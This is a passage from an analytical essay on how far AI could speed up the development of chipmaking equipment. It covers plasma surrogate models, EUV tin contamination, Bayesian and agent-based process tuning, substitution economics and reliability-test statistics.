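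These models have to cover very different scales. A chamber holds a wafer 300 millimetres across, while a hole in a modern chip may be 30 nanometres wide, ten million times narrower. The time scales are as far apart. In one set of simulations in *AI4Plasma I* (Zou, Liao and colleagues, 2026), each voltage cycle lasted 18 to 147 nanoseconds, and the code had to follow at least 300 cycles before the plasma settled. Those cycles cover 6 to 44 microseconds of real time, and each simulation took 3.8 hours on one processor core. An etch step lasts seconds or minutes, and the chamber walls change over days. Modellers therefore assume that the plasma stays in its settled state and calculate the slower changes separately.

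More computing power can help with the range of scales, but it can't supply the missing data on reactions. An electron that hits a gas molecule may bounce off, excite the molecule, break it apart or knock out another electron. A model needs the probability of each outcome, called a cross section, at every relevant energy, and the rates at which the resulting fragments react with one another. Such data are sometimes scarce, according to *Machine learning for advancing low-temperature plasma modeling and simulation* (2023).

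*QDB* (2017) compares a simulation of silicon etching in a mixture of two fluorine-containing gases and oxygen with measurements from the German chipmaker Infineon. The modellers merged the known reactions for the separate gases, added some missing reactions between the fragments, and took their numbers for the surface from earlier work. They did not know how much of the machine's electrical power reached the plasma, so they assumed 40%, which they thought was almost certainly too high.

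The simulated etch rates were higher than those Infineon measured. The modellers attributed the difference to the power they had assumed, so they compared trends instead. In both the simulation and the measurements, the etch rate rose with power, fell with pressure, and was higher with oxygen in the mixture than with nitrogen and hydrogen. An engineer could have used the model to choose between the two gas mixtures, but not to promise a customer a particular etch rate.

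Surfaces are harder to simulate than gases because their behaviour depends on their history. A wall coated with a film of reaction products can absorb fragments that a clean wall would send back into the plasma. The probability that a particle sticks also varies with the material and conditions. In *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025), a study of coating deep, narrow holes one atomic layer at a time, the probabilities of sticking and recombination span three orders of magnitude.

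That work also suggests a way to take fewer measurements. The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from one or two growth profiles, how long a surface must be exposed before it is fully covered. Engineers could in principle get such profiles from a test wafer instead of measuring each probability separately, though they would still have to process the wafer.

### Contamination that builds up over months

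A tin film a few nanometres thick is enough to make part of an EUV collector mirror almost useless, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination* (2020). Keeping the mirror clean enough is very difficult because the source uses 50,000 droplets a second, each 30 micrometres wide, which is about five milligrams of tin a second. That is enough to cover a square metre with a film three nanometres thick in under five seconds.

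Hydrogen gas flows over the mirror and slows the tin down. It also cleans the mirror, because EUV light and the hot plasma split hydrogen molecules into atoms that react with tin to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. But hydrogen absorbs EUV light, which limits how much engineers can use. ASML typically accepts a loss of 20 to 30% of the light. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) explains that at the low pressure this allows, hydrogen flows are only partly effective, and the mirror stays clean only if tin arrives slowly enough.

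Stannane can also break up again before it leaves and put its tin back on a surface. Fomenkov and colleagues express this as

K_net = K_formation × (1 − K_redeposition)

where K_net is the net rate at which the hydrogen removes tin, K_formation is the rate at which stannane forms and K_redeposition is the fraction of the tin that returns. If 95% of the tin returned, the net rate would be 5% of the formation rate. A model that put the returning fraction at 90% would be wrong by only five percentage points but would predict cleaning twice as fast as it really was.

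Small errors also accumulate. Suppose tin arrives on the mirror at 1 nanometre an hour and the hydrogen removes 0.99. A model that overstated the cleaning rate by 1% would predict a clean mirror. The real mirror would gain a hundredth of a nanometre an hour, which no one would notice in a day's test, but after a month it would have gained about 7 nanometres and lost most of its reflectivity.

Conditions inside the source also change with contamination and power. Stannane breaks up more readily on surfaces that already have tin on them, so a dirty source becomes harder to clean. Raising the power heats and thins the gas between the plasma and the mirror, so the gas protects the mirror less. Engineers who solve the contamination problem at 100 watts may therefore have to solve it again at 250 watts.

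Some contamination also arrives in rare, large events. Tin collects on the chamber walls, melts and drips onto the collector, which faces upwards. A simulation that averages over billions of shots will not show when a particular drop falls. Particles also bounce off the walls, and a few may travel on into the scanner, where they can damage optics that are expensive to replace. A shield blocks nearly all the particles that fly straight from the plasma towards the scanner, but not those that have bounced. Carbon builds up on the mirrors too. *Characterization of carbon contamination under ion and hot atom bombardment* (2014) studied this by exposing test mirrors to a real tin plasma, and found that hydrogen notably slowed the build-up.

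Researchers simulate parts of the process. *Simulations of EUV Induced Hydrogen Plasmas and In-Situ Tin Cleaning* covers the hydrogen plasma, the removal of tin from the mirrors and the return of stannane. It applies the Hybrid Plasma Equipment Model, which engineers also use for etch chambers, to an idealised EUV tool. The simulations can show which hydrogen flows matter most, but engineers cannot compare their results directly with how long a collector lasts in a fab.

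Measuring collector lifetimes took time. By 2017, ASML had shown that a collector could last more than 100 billion pulses. Firing 100 billion pulses takes 23 days without interruption at 50,000 pulses a second. The original goal of 30,000 hours is 5.4 trillion pulses at that rate, 54 times as many.

### What the new surrogate models can do

Zou and his co-authors, most of them at a Huawei research centre in Hong Kong, tested five types of surrogate model on simulations of a standard research chamber filled with argon. They ran 1,000 two-dimensional simulations with different voltages, pressures and frequencies, trained each surrogate on up to 800 of them and checked it against 200 others. The surrogates predicted the densities of electrons and ions, the electric potential and the electron temperature at every point in the chamber.

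For conditions well inside the range, the two best types of surrogate came within 1% of the simulations after training on 100 cases. Near the edges of the range, the best type needed 400 cases to do the same, and another needed 800. With all 800 cases, the lowest error was 0.13% well inside the range and 0.55% near the edges. The edge cases still lay within the limits of the training data, so these figures do not measure how a surrogate would perform in a new range of pressures or voltages.

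A computer with 64 processor cores, like those the researchers used, could run the 800 training simulations in about two days. A search through 10,000 combinations of settings would take about 38,000 core-hours with the original solver. With a surrogate, it would take about 3,000 core-hours for the training data, plus a little for training and running the network, which is roughly a twelvefold reduction. If 200 training cases gave enough accuracy, the reduction would be about 50-fold.

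A surrogate for real etching would take more work to build, because argon is a single gas with simple chemistry, whereas etchers use mixtures whose molecules break into many reactive fragments. The four quantities in the study also don't include how fast the wafer etches or how straight the holes are, which is what a chipmaker wants to know.

Many plasma surrogates also work only for the reactor shape they were trained on. That is good enough for finding better settings on an existing machine but much less useful for designing a new one. *AI4Plasma II* (2026) extends the approach to chambers with different gaps between the plates. The gap is only one dimension of a chamber, though an important one. A surrogate that also covered gas inlets and wafer holders could compare designs before anyone machined a part.

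Surrogates can also connect simulations that work at different scales. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026) links individual reactions on a surface to the flow of gas above it, and replaces much of the slow surface calculation with a surrogate. For all but two of the chemical species, the surrogates reproduced how the deposition rate rose with pressure and then fell. As in the argon study, the researchers measured accuracy against a fuller simulation, not a real machine.

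Companies are applying these methods to process development. Zou and colleagues cite work at Samsung that combines plasma simulations, deep-learning surrogates and automatic optimisation.

### Slow calculations and missing measurements

A surrogate can run thousands of times faster than the simulation it was trained on, but it inherits that simulation's errors. If a simulation overstates an etch rate by 30% and a surrogate reproduces the simulation to within 1%, the surrogate will overstate the real rate by about 29 to 31%.

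AI can therefore fully solve the problem only where the physics is well understood and the solver is slow. If a model lacks a reaction rate or sticking probability, someone usually has to measure it. The table applies this distinction to the problems above.

| What engineers want to predict | Main obstacle | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma in a simple gas such as argon | Slow solver | Surrogate models |
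| Light given off by tin ions | Incomplete atomic data | More complete atomic calculations, checked against measured spectra |
| Etch rate in a new gas mixture | Unknown reaction rates and surface behaviour | Measured rates, and tests on wafers |
| Tin on the collector after a year | Small errors that accumulate, rare events and changing surfaces | Long runs in a real source |

The tin ions show that the distinction is not fixed. Their structure follows from the laws of quantum mechanics, so researchers could in principle calculate it without an experiment. The calculation is very difficult, but many skilled AI researchers with enough computing power might do it much better than the few specialists now working on it. Sheil and colleagues treat such calculations, if highly accurate, as one way to check the codes' data, alongside measured spectra. They still call for experiments that measure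 how many electrons the tin loses in a plasma like the one in an EUV source.

Machine learning may fill in some missing gas data. The 2023 review of machine learning for plasma models describes networks that infer cross sections from other data. One researcher trained a model on ionisation cross sections he had computed from quantum theory. Such models could reduce the number of laboratory measurements needed, though a model trained on computed cross sections will also repeat their errors.

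AI will probably help least with contamination. Nobody knows the exact condition of a chamber wall after six months of use, and better quantum calculations would not reveal it. ASML has a great deal of data from light sources already in fabs, and engineers could fit a model to it. The model would be most reliable for a new machine with the same power, gas flow and materials, but a new generation usually changes at least one of them.

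### Good enough to choose the next test

Proponents can reply that a simulation can be useful without being right about everything. If it identifies the 10 or fewer designs out of 100 that are worth building, engineers can skip at least 90 prototypes, even if its numbers are off.

ASML has used this argument for its own simulations. Michael Purvis, an ASML scientist, says in I-Connect007's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* that he expects the partnership with Livermore to help the company "quickly zoom into the most promising technology development approaches" and so bring more powerful sources to market sooner. According to a conference abstract published by SPIE, the optics society, the modelling should speed up learning and give insight where experimental results are not available. Neither source gives an example of a test that ASML skipped.

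The comparison with Infineon's etcher supports the argument, because the model predicted the right direction for every change tested even though its etch rates were wrong. This is because some errors affect every design alike. For example, a model that assumes too much power in the chamber overstates the etch rate for both gas mixtures, so the better mixture still ranks higher.

The argument is weaker when the error differs from one design to the next. The codes at the 2020 workshop differed on how pure tin's light can be and on the temperature at which it is purest. Two teams using different codes could have aimed for different plasmas, so at least one would have tested the wrong one next. Ranking also becomes unreliable when the candidates are close. A code with an error of 20% can distinguish a source with 5% efficiency from one with 2%, but it can't reliably distinguish 5% from 4.8%,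 and most of the choices left late in a project are that close.

Simulation should save the most prototypes on new versions of existing machines. Engineers can correct the model with measurements from the previous version, and most of its remaining errors will be the same for both designs. A new type of machine, such as a successor to EUV, has no earlier version to measure, so the first prototypes would have to supply much of the data the simulations need. AI could make the simulations useful sooner by extracting more information from each measurement.

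## Whether better choices can reduce the number of experiments

Even where engineers have to test real hardware, they may need fewer tests if they choose them better. Most of the evidence comes from process tuning, the search for a complete set of settings, called a recipe, that makes a finished machine produce the required result on a wafer. Tuning is only part of developing a machine, but toolmakers do a lot of it because they have to show chipmakers that a new machine can run their processes.

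### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game at Lam Research in which engineers and algorithms competed to develop the same etching process at the lowest cost. Lam used a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison.

The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide by choosing 11 settings, including pressure, gas flows, power and temperature. After each attempt they received six measurements, such as the hole's depth and its width at the top. A recipe succeeded only if all six met the target, and a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Lam estimated these prices from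 its actual costs.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually tried about four recipes at a time and almost always changed only one or two settings. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet all six requirements at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, which would pay for 84 recipes in 21 batches of four.

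The three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then tries a recipe that looks promising or informative, updates the model and repeats. Each algorithm ran 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. Lam normally stopped a run once it had cost as much as the best engineer had spent, and only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less. Lam let one run continue, and it cost $739,000, seven times what the engineer spent.

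Combining the engineer with the algorithms worked much better. The researchers gave the algorithms the best engineer's data up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range of settings to search, and the engineer made no further choices. At the earliest handover, even the better algorithms beat the engineer in fewer than half of their runs. At the third, the strongest algorithm had a median total cost of $52,000, just under half of what the engineer had spent alone. Later handovers cost more, because the engineer's extra recipes added more to the total than their data saved.

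Lam found the best handover point only in hindsight. In a 2023 interview with Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik says that a fairly wide range of handover points would still have saved money. She also guesses that halving the cost might roughly halve the time.

The prices in the game give some reason to doubt that guess. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, so each recipe cost $2,000 and took a full round of etching and measuring. A $52,000 run would therefore have taken between 10 and 26 rounds, depending on how much of the money the engineer spent on batches of four recipes. The engineer working alone needed 21 rounds. The engineer and algorithm together used at most 42 recipes instead of 84, but they may have had to wait for results almost as often.

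Newer methods might remove some of that waiting. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) mentions an approach in which the algorithm suggests several experiments at once and an expert helps choose among them.

The game covered one simulated process and a handful of engineers. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that Lam was already using the approach on real processes "with good results", but she gave no figures. The algorithms were also at a disadvantage because they had no information about plasmas and did not use the pictures of the etched hole that the engineers saw. Later AI systems might not have these limitations.

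### What followed in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, report finding a suitable etching recipe in five rounds, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. One of the researchers had also worked on the Lam game. The team first trains a neural network to imitate the machine, then trains a second network to predict the settings that will produce a desired result, and corrects the second network with a few rounds on the machine itself.

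The comparison is uneven because the count of five rounds excludes the data used to train the imitation, and the other two figures come from Lam's paper rather than a new test on the same simulator. The "machine" was also a simulation. The algorithm set two of the eleven parameters, the flows of methane and oxygen, outside the ranges Lam's engineers had searched, so it may have found something they missed or exploited an error in the simulation.

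Language models could help with the early part of the search, where Lam's algorithms wasted most of their trials. Yanguas-Gil tested this in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026), using a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas should stop reacting once the surface is full, and the task was to find short exposures that still filled it. Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, mostly needed 10 to 15 trials, about as many as human experts use. In half the runs, the film grew within 2% of the maximum rate per cycle.

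An earlier algorithm of his needed almost ten times as many trials, but its problem was harder because it also tuned the pauses between exposures. Still, knowledge clearly helped. Without a starting guess, the o3 agent needed an average of 21 trials for one process. A one-sentence hint about the gas or the expected growth cut this to between 13 and 16.

The agents were much worse at noticing faults. Yanguas-Gil added one that made the film keep growing for as long as the first gas flowed, so that no exposure was long enough to finish the reaction. The o3 agent detected it in only three to six runs out of ten, depending on how strong the fault was. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but whether it found the fault depended on which exposure times it tried. An agent that does few experiments can miss a problem that a more thorough search would have found, and a toolmaker might then discover it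 much later, at a customer's site.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* is closer to the parts of an EUV machine.

That 2026 paper describes a language-model agent that wrote recipes for coating a mirror with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, much as EUV mirrors alternate molybdenum and silicon. A real machine then deposited the coatings. The agent started from the laboratory's calibration records, and the first mirrors missed the intended thickness of each pair of layers by 20%. One round of measurement and correction reduced the error to 2.26%, and a second reduced it to 0.79%, within the 3% limit the researchers had set beforehand. They made only four samples and did not compare the agent with an engineer, who could probably have made the same corrections.

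The most realistic trial took place on an industrial machine that cuts finished wafers into separate chips with a laser. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to choose 11 settings for three successive passes of the laser. To limit the number of slow tests, the algorithm relied on quick optical measurements at first and added tests that break the chips only later. On bare silicon it needed 94 trials and then 15 more, which took about three weeks and three wafers. Experts usually need two to four weeks to do this by hand.

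The automated search therefore saved the experts' time but hardly any calendar time. It did find better settings, though, which made the process 34% faster than the experts' on wafers with finished circuits and left the chips just as strong. An expert then adjusted that process and made it faster still, so the expert and the search together did better than either alone, as in Lam's game.

When each trial is a software run, a few trials can already produce good results. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that adjusts the recipes for correcting lithography masks. With ten runs of a commercial program per case, the agent did better than seven other methods, including Bayesian optimisation, though nobody printed wafers with the results.

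Claims about "self-driving laboratories", in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, need some care because the reported speedup depends heavily on the comparison. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the acceleration factor, which measures how much faster an algorithm reaches a goal than a reference strategy. In Lam's game, random guessing would have taken about 33,000 recipes on average. The run that cost $739,000 used roughly 380, which made it almost 90 times faster than guessing, but it cost seven times as much as the best engineer's work.

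### From tuning a process to developing a machine

*Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* outlines a future in which engineers do most of their trials virtually and use a few well-chosen physical runs to calibrate and check the simulations. Some processes are far from that. The laser-cutting work needed 109 physical trials, partly because no accurate simulator of the process exists.

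Running a hundred trials is practical when changing a setting takes seconds, but not when each trial requires building a new laser system, as happened twice while engineers raised the power of the EUV source. Such choices depend on judgement from very few examples, which none of these experiments tested.

Algorithms should help more once a prototype runs and engineers are adjusting it. The EUV source team may have been at that stage in the last six months before the source reached 250 watts. If the team spent much of that time looking for good combinations of settings, its work resembled the late stage of Lam's game, where algorithms did best. Better choices of experiments would have saved little time if the team was instead replacing and repairing parts.

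In the earlier example, faster desk work alone cut a ten-year project to 6.4 years, six of which were physical work. If half of those six years were spent on rounds of testing, and better choices halved the number of rounds, the project would take 4.9 years.

### Thinking as a substitute for experiments

Economists would ask how easily thinking can stand in for experiments. They often describe such trade-offs with a formula known as the CES production function:

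Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)E^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of progress, L the amount of thinking, E the number of experiments and a the weight of thinking, between 0 and 1. Y, L and E all equal 1 today. The number r determines how well one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. With an elasticity above 1, thinking could replace experiments altogether.

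If r is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and with experiments fixed, more thinking can speed up progress only to a limit. Suppose a = 0.5. With r = −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), the term for thinking shrinks to zero as thinking grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(−1), or 2. Unlimited thinking therefore at most doubles the pace. With r = −0.4 (an elasticity of about 0.71), the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

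| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

With ten times as much thinking, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. The elasticity matters far more once AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much thinking as people do now, which is the situation Forethought considers.

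With r = −1 and E = 1, the formula becomes 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)), which is Amdahl's law with a as the share of desk work and L as the speed-up. The earlier estimates for EUV used this law, so they assumed an elasticity of 0.5. Anyone who thinks that good ideas can save experiments is in effect arguing for a higher elasticity.

The limit on the speedup also depends on the weight a. Desk work took an estimated 18% to 45% of the time in developing EUV. If a lies in that range and the elasticity is 0.71, unlimited thinking speeds up progress by at most 1.6 to 4.5 times. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, as Forethought assumes, the limit rises to almost 10 times.

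Direct measurements of this elasticity are hard to find. The research organisation Epoch AI cited a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and said it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a response to Epoch's argument, gives the range of economic estimates of r as −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. These figures describe workers and equipment producing goods, so they are only a rough guide to engineers and experiments.

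With a = 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking could maintain the old pace with half as many experiments. In Lam's game, the combined method reached the target with no more than half the engineer's recipes, so the elasticity in process tuning is probably higher than 0.5, unless thinking has a much larger weight. But the game simulated a single etch step, so it is only weak evidence about a whole machine.

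### Do the arguments for AI research apply to machines?

Davidson thinks the economic estimates are too pessimistic for AI research, where experiments are run on computers, and he expects r to lie between −0.2 and 0. Several of his arguments concern the estimates themselves, which are hard to get right and come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI might multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. These doubts apply equally to toolmaking, but they don't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

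Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. He expects fast-thinking AI to reorganise AI research within days or weeks. A toolmaker could similarly fit prototypes with many more sensors, so that its AI systems had more data to analyse from each run. But designing, building and installing the sensors would take much longer.

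His point about ability is the one that applies best to toolmaking. Economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research might also become smarter. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best. Lam's senior engineers needed half as much money as the junior ones on the same simulated machine, so skill can replace experiments in toolmaking too. Nobody has measured how much better than the best engineer an AI system could be.

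Another argument about AI research hardly applies to chipmaking tools. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same computers, so progress eases the shortage of computing power. But a better understanding of etching does not let a test chamber process twice as many wafers.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausible for AI research. He thinks unlimited researchers could speed it up more than tenfold by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping bad ones early. He admits that most of these options have no clear counterpart in manufacturing, and gives a washing machine factory as an example. A toolmaker's laboratory falls between that factory and an AI company. Its engineers can test a light source without the rest of the scanner, and the laser-cutting work needed fewer slow tests because it started with quick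 ones. But small tests can mislead, since a light source that fires only twice a second reveals little about how tin builds up in production.

His last argument is that only one of several routes needs to succeed, so AI researchers can take whichever depends least on experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues more generally that a system that predicted results better than people do could raise research output without more experiments. Its example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and so avoids much of the laborious work of measuring them.

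At the start of a project, toolmakers can still compare light sources or decide to improve an older kind of machine. Once they have chosen a design, every essential part has to work, and the one that takes longest to develop delays the whole machine. Toolmakers working on a new kind of light source also have nothing like the large collection of measured protein structures that AlphaFold learned from.

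## How long it takes to show that a machine is reliable

Well-chosen tests can help engineers find good settings sooner, but a reliability test consists mostly of letting a machine run. A one-day trial will probably pass without a breakdown whether the machine fails every 200 hours or every 1,000. Telling the two apart takes weeks of running, however good the analysis.

### How the industry counts failures

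Toolmakers and chipmakers use a shared set of definitions, SEMI E10, to set performance requirements when they negotiate purchases and service contracts, according to Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*. The industry association SEMI first published E10 in 1986. It sorts all of a machine's time into six states: producing, standing by, running engineers' experiments, down for planned maintenance, down unexpectedly, and outside its scheduled hours, such as during a factory holiday. Only unexpected downtime counts as failure.

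Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the length of an observation period divided by the number of failures in it. Short interruptions may not count as failures. According to Weidman's *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment* (2009), E10 calls an interruption an assist if an operator can restart the machine without replacing anything except consumables and it then runs to specification.

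E10 defines availability as the probability that a machine will be able to do its job when needed. Companies usually calculate it by adding up the hours when the machine was producing, standing by or running experiments, and dividing by total hours. Some fabs leave out the hours spent on experiments, because production staff cannot use the machine then. Others leave unscheduled hours out of the total. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes four versions of this calculation, so two companies can report different availability for the same machine.

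Weidman, who was the reliability engineer at the American toolmaker NEXX Systems, gave figures for one of its deposition machines. NEXX specified a mean time between failures of 250 hours and an availability above 85%, and the machines typically reached 90% availability. Planned maintenance took about 7% of the time, which leaves about 3% for repairs. With one failure every 250 hours, each repair would take seven or eight hours.

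### Proving a given MTBF

The simplest reliability test is to run the machine for a set time and accept it if nothing fails. If failures strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−T/MTBF). For a confidence level C, a machine that only just misses its target should have a chance of no more than 1 − C of passing. This gives the length of the test:

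T = MTBF × (−ln(1 − C))

To show a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 hours with 90% confidence, a machine has to run for about 2,300 hours, or 96 days, without a failure. Five machines running at the same time would need about 460 hours each, or 19 days. At 50% confidence the test needs only 693 hours in total, but PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* warns against reading much into such a result, because a machine with an MTBF of exactly 1,000 hours would pass half the time.

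Good machines often fail this test too. A machine with a true MTBF of 2,000 hours, twice the target, would run for 2,300 hours without a failure only 32% of the time. Testers can allow a failure if they make the test longer. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, describes a "three times rule" in which a system runs for three times the required MTBF and may fail once, which gives 80% confidence. Under that rule, the 2,000-hour machine would pass 56% of the time.

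Most chipmaking tools fail often enough that reliability tests are fairly short. NEXX could have shown a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 250 hours with 90% confidence in 24 days on one machine. Customers add their own acceptance rules, but a few weeks matter little in a development cycle that lasts years. Raising the MTBF to its target takes much longer than the test.

### How reliability grows

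A new machine usually starts far below its target and improves as engineers find faults and design them out. In 1964, J. T. Duane noticed a pattern in how this happens. He took the total running time, divided it by the number of failures so far to get the cumulative MTBF, and plotted the result against running time, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line, which means that

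cumulative MTBF = K × T^β

where T is the total running time, K is a constant and β is the growth slope. NIST's *Duane plots*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, reports that β lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all tests meant to improve reliability. Small differences in β have large effects on the running time a project needs.

| Growth slope β | Running time to double the MTBF | Running time to raise it tenfold |
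|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times the starting hours | 2,150 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 46 times |

In NIST's example, a machine ran for 1,500 hours and failed eight times. The cumulative MTBF at the end was 187 hours, but this average includes the early weeks, when the machine was less reliable. The slope was 0.437, and dividing 187 by 1 − 0.437 gives the MTBF the machine had reached by the end, about 333 hours.

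If the same trend continued, the machine would need to run for about 18,500 hours in total, or more than two years, to reach 1,000 hours. Five machines could accumulate those hours in about five months if engineers applied every fix to all five immediately.

The Crow-AMSAA model builds on Duane's pattern by treating failures as random events whose rate falls as a power of running time. This lets engineers check whether an apparent improvement might be luck, which Duane's plot does not allow, according to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*. The model also assumes that the failure rate stays constant once engineers stop making improvements, because running a machine reveals its faults but does not remove them.

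It takes a surprising number of failures to rule out luck as the reason a machine seems to be getting more reliable. NIST's *Trend and growth plotting (Duane plots)* describes a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours while engineers traced every failure to its root cause. The time between failures clearly grew, but one of the statistical tests for improvement only just reached 95% confidence. In a smaller example with five failures, the same test could not confirm any improvement. As a machine improves, it fails less often, so its engineers learn more slowly.

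The power law may overstate how much a machine improves during long tests. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a NASA paper, objects that the law assumes growth continues for as long as the test does. A related paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, proposes a simpler model, with a short burst of early failures followed by a constant failure rate. Suppose a machine fails ten times in its first 100 hours and then once every 1,000 hours. Its cumulative MTBF would rise from 100 hours after 1,100 hours of running to 505 hours after 10,100. Duane's line fitted to those figures would show growth over that period, although the machine did not improve.

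### What faster diagnosis would change

The table gives only running hours, but a project also loses time whenever the machine is stopped. Suppose a machine fails eight times in 1,500 hours, as in NIST's example, and that each time engineers need ten days to find the cause and four days to make and fit a new part. The test would take about 175 days, and the machine would run for only 62 of them. If AI cut the diagnosis to one day, the test would take about 103 days. Even with instant diagnosis, it would take about 95 days.

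AI might also reduce the running hours themselves. NIST gives two possible reasons for a slope as low as 0.3: an inexperienced team, or many kinds of failure that nobody understands well. AI might help in both cases by supplying the missing knowledge. If it raised the slope from 0.4 to 0.6, a tenfold improvement in MTBF would take about one-seventh as much running time. This is probably the strongest argument for large savings in reliability work, but it is untested, and NIST says 0.6 is close to the best that any team achieves.

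Some faults remain because engineers have not yet worked on them. Weidman analysed 64 failures on NEXX's machines that belonged to the 13 most common kinds. Engineers had completed a design improvement for 24, had one in progress for seven, and had not started on the other 33. Weidman notes that the status was out of date, and NEXX was only one company, but AI could help with a backlog like this by proposing and checking design changes.

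Engineers must then show that a fix works, using the same formula as for any other reliability test. If a valve sticks about once every 2,000 hours and someone redesigns it, engineers need 4,600 hours without sticking to be 90% confident that the new valve is better. An AI system that understood exactly why the valve stuck might need less evidence. For example, it might measure the force needed to move the valve and show that this force no longer rises with use.

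### Random faults and wear

Extra machines shorten a test only if failures are random. With a constant failure rate, running one unit for 100 hours is equivalent to running ten units for 10 hours each, according to Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculation*. This works for faults that are as likely in the first hour as in the thousandth, such as a software crash or a wafer slipping in a robot's grip.

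A seal that wears through after 5,000 hours is different, because ten new seals that each run for 500 hours will all look fine. Engineers often describe wear with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a part survives to time t is

exp(−(t/η)^k)

where η is the part's characteristic life and k describes how the failure rate changes with age. If k is 1, failures are random. If k is above 1, older parts fail more often. To demonstrate a given life with n parts and no failures, the time each part must run is proportional to 1/n^(1/k). When k is 1, ten parts cut the test to a tenth. When k is 3, they cut it only to 46%, and 100 parts still leave 22%.

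Mirror contamination in an EUV machine is more like wear. By 2021 the collector mirror lost 10% of its performance over 200 billion laser pulses, according to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of an ASML conference talk. At 50,000 pulses a second, that many pulses take 46 days of continuous firing.

Engineers can measure such a decline as it happens, without waiting for the mirror to become useless. Ten days of data would be enough to predict the rest if the decline were steady, but tin builds up unevenly and sometimes arrives in large drips, so the forecast could be far off.

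### Accelerated tests

Toolmakers can also make parts age faster. ASTM, a standards organisation, lists higher power, voltage, mechanical load, humidity, vibration and temperature as ways to do this. For heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which gives the factor by which a hotter test speeds up ageing:

A = exp[(E/k_B) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy (the energy barrier the ageing process must overcome), k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and both temperatures are in kelvin. If a part normally runs at 40 °C and its activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 80 °C ages it about 19 times faster. At that rate, 66 days of testing would be equivalent to the 30,000 hours of operation that engineers once wanted from the most critical parts of the EUV source.

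The result depends on the activation energy being right. If it were 0.5 electronvolts, the test would speed up ageing only eightfold, and the 66 days would represent about 13,000 hours. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* makes a similar point about tests that allow no failures. Companies usually accelerate these tests, so the conclusion rests on an assumed law of ageing, which a single test cannot check.

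Harsher conditions can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use, or hide ones that would. A hotter chamber wall might melt tin that would normally stay solid. Increasing the power of an EUV source to age its collector faster would change how well the hydrogen protects it. AI could help engineers choose stresses that speed up the relevant failure process, and it could compare results at several stress levels to estimate the activation energy, but someone would still have to run the tests at each level.

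### How EUV machines became more reliable

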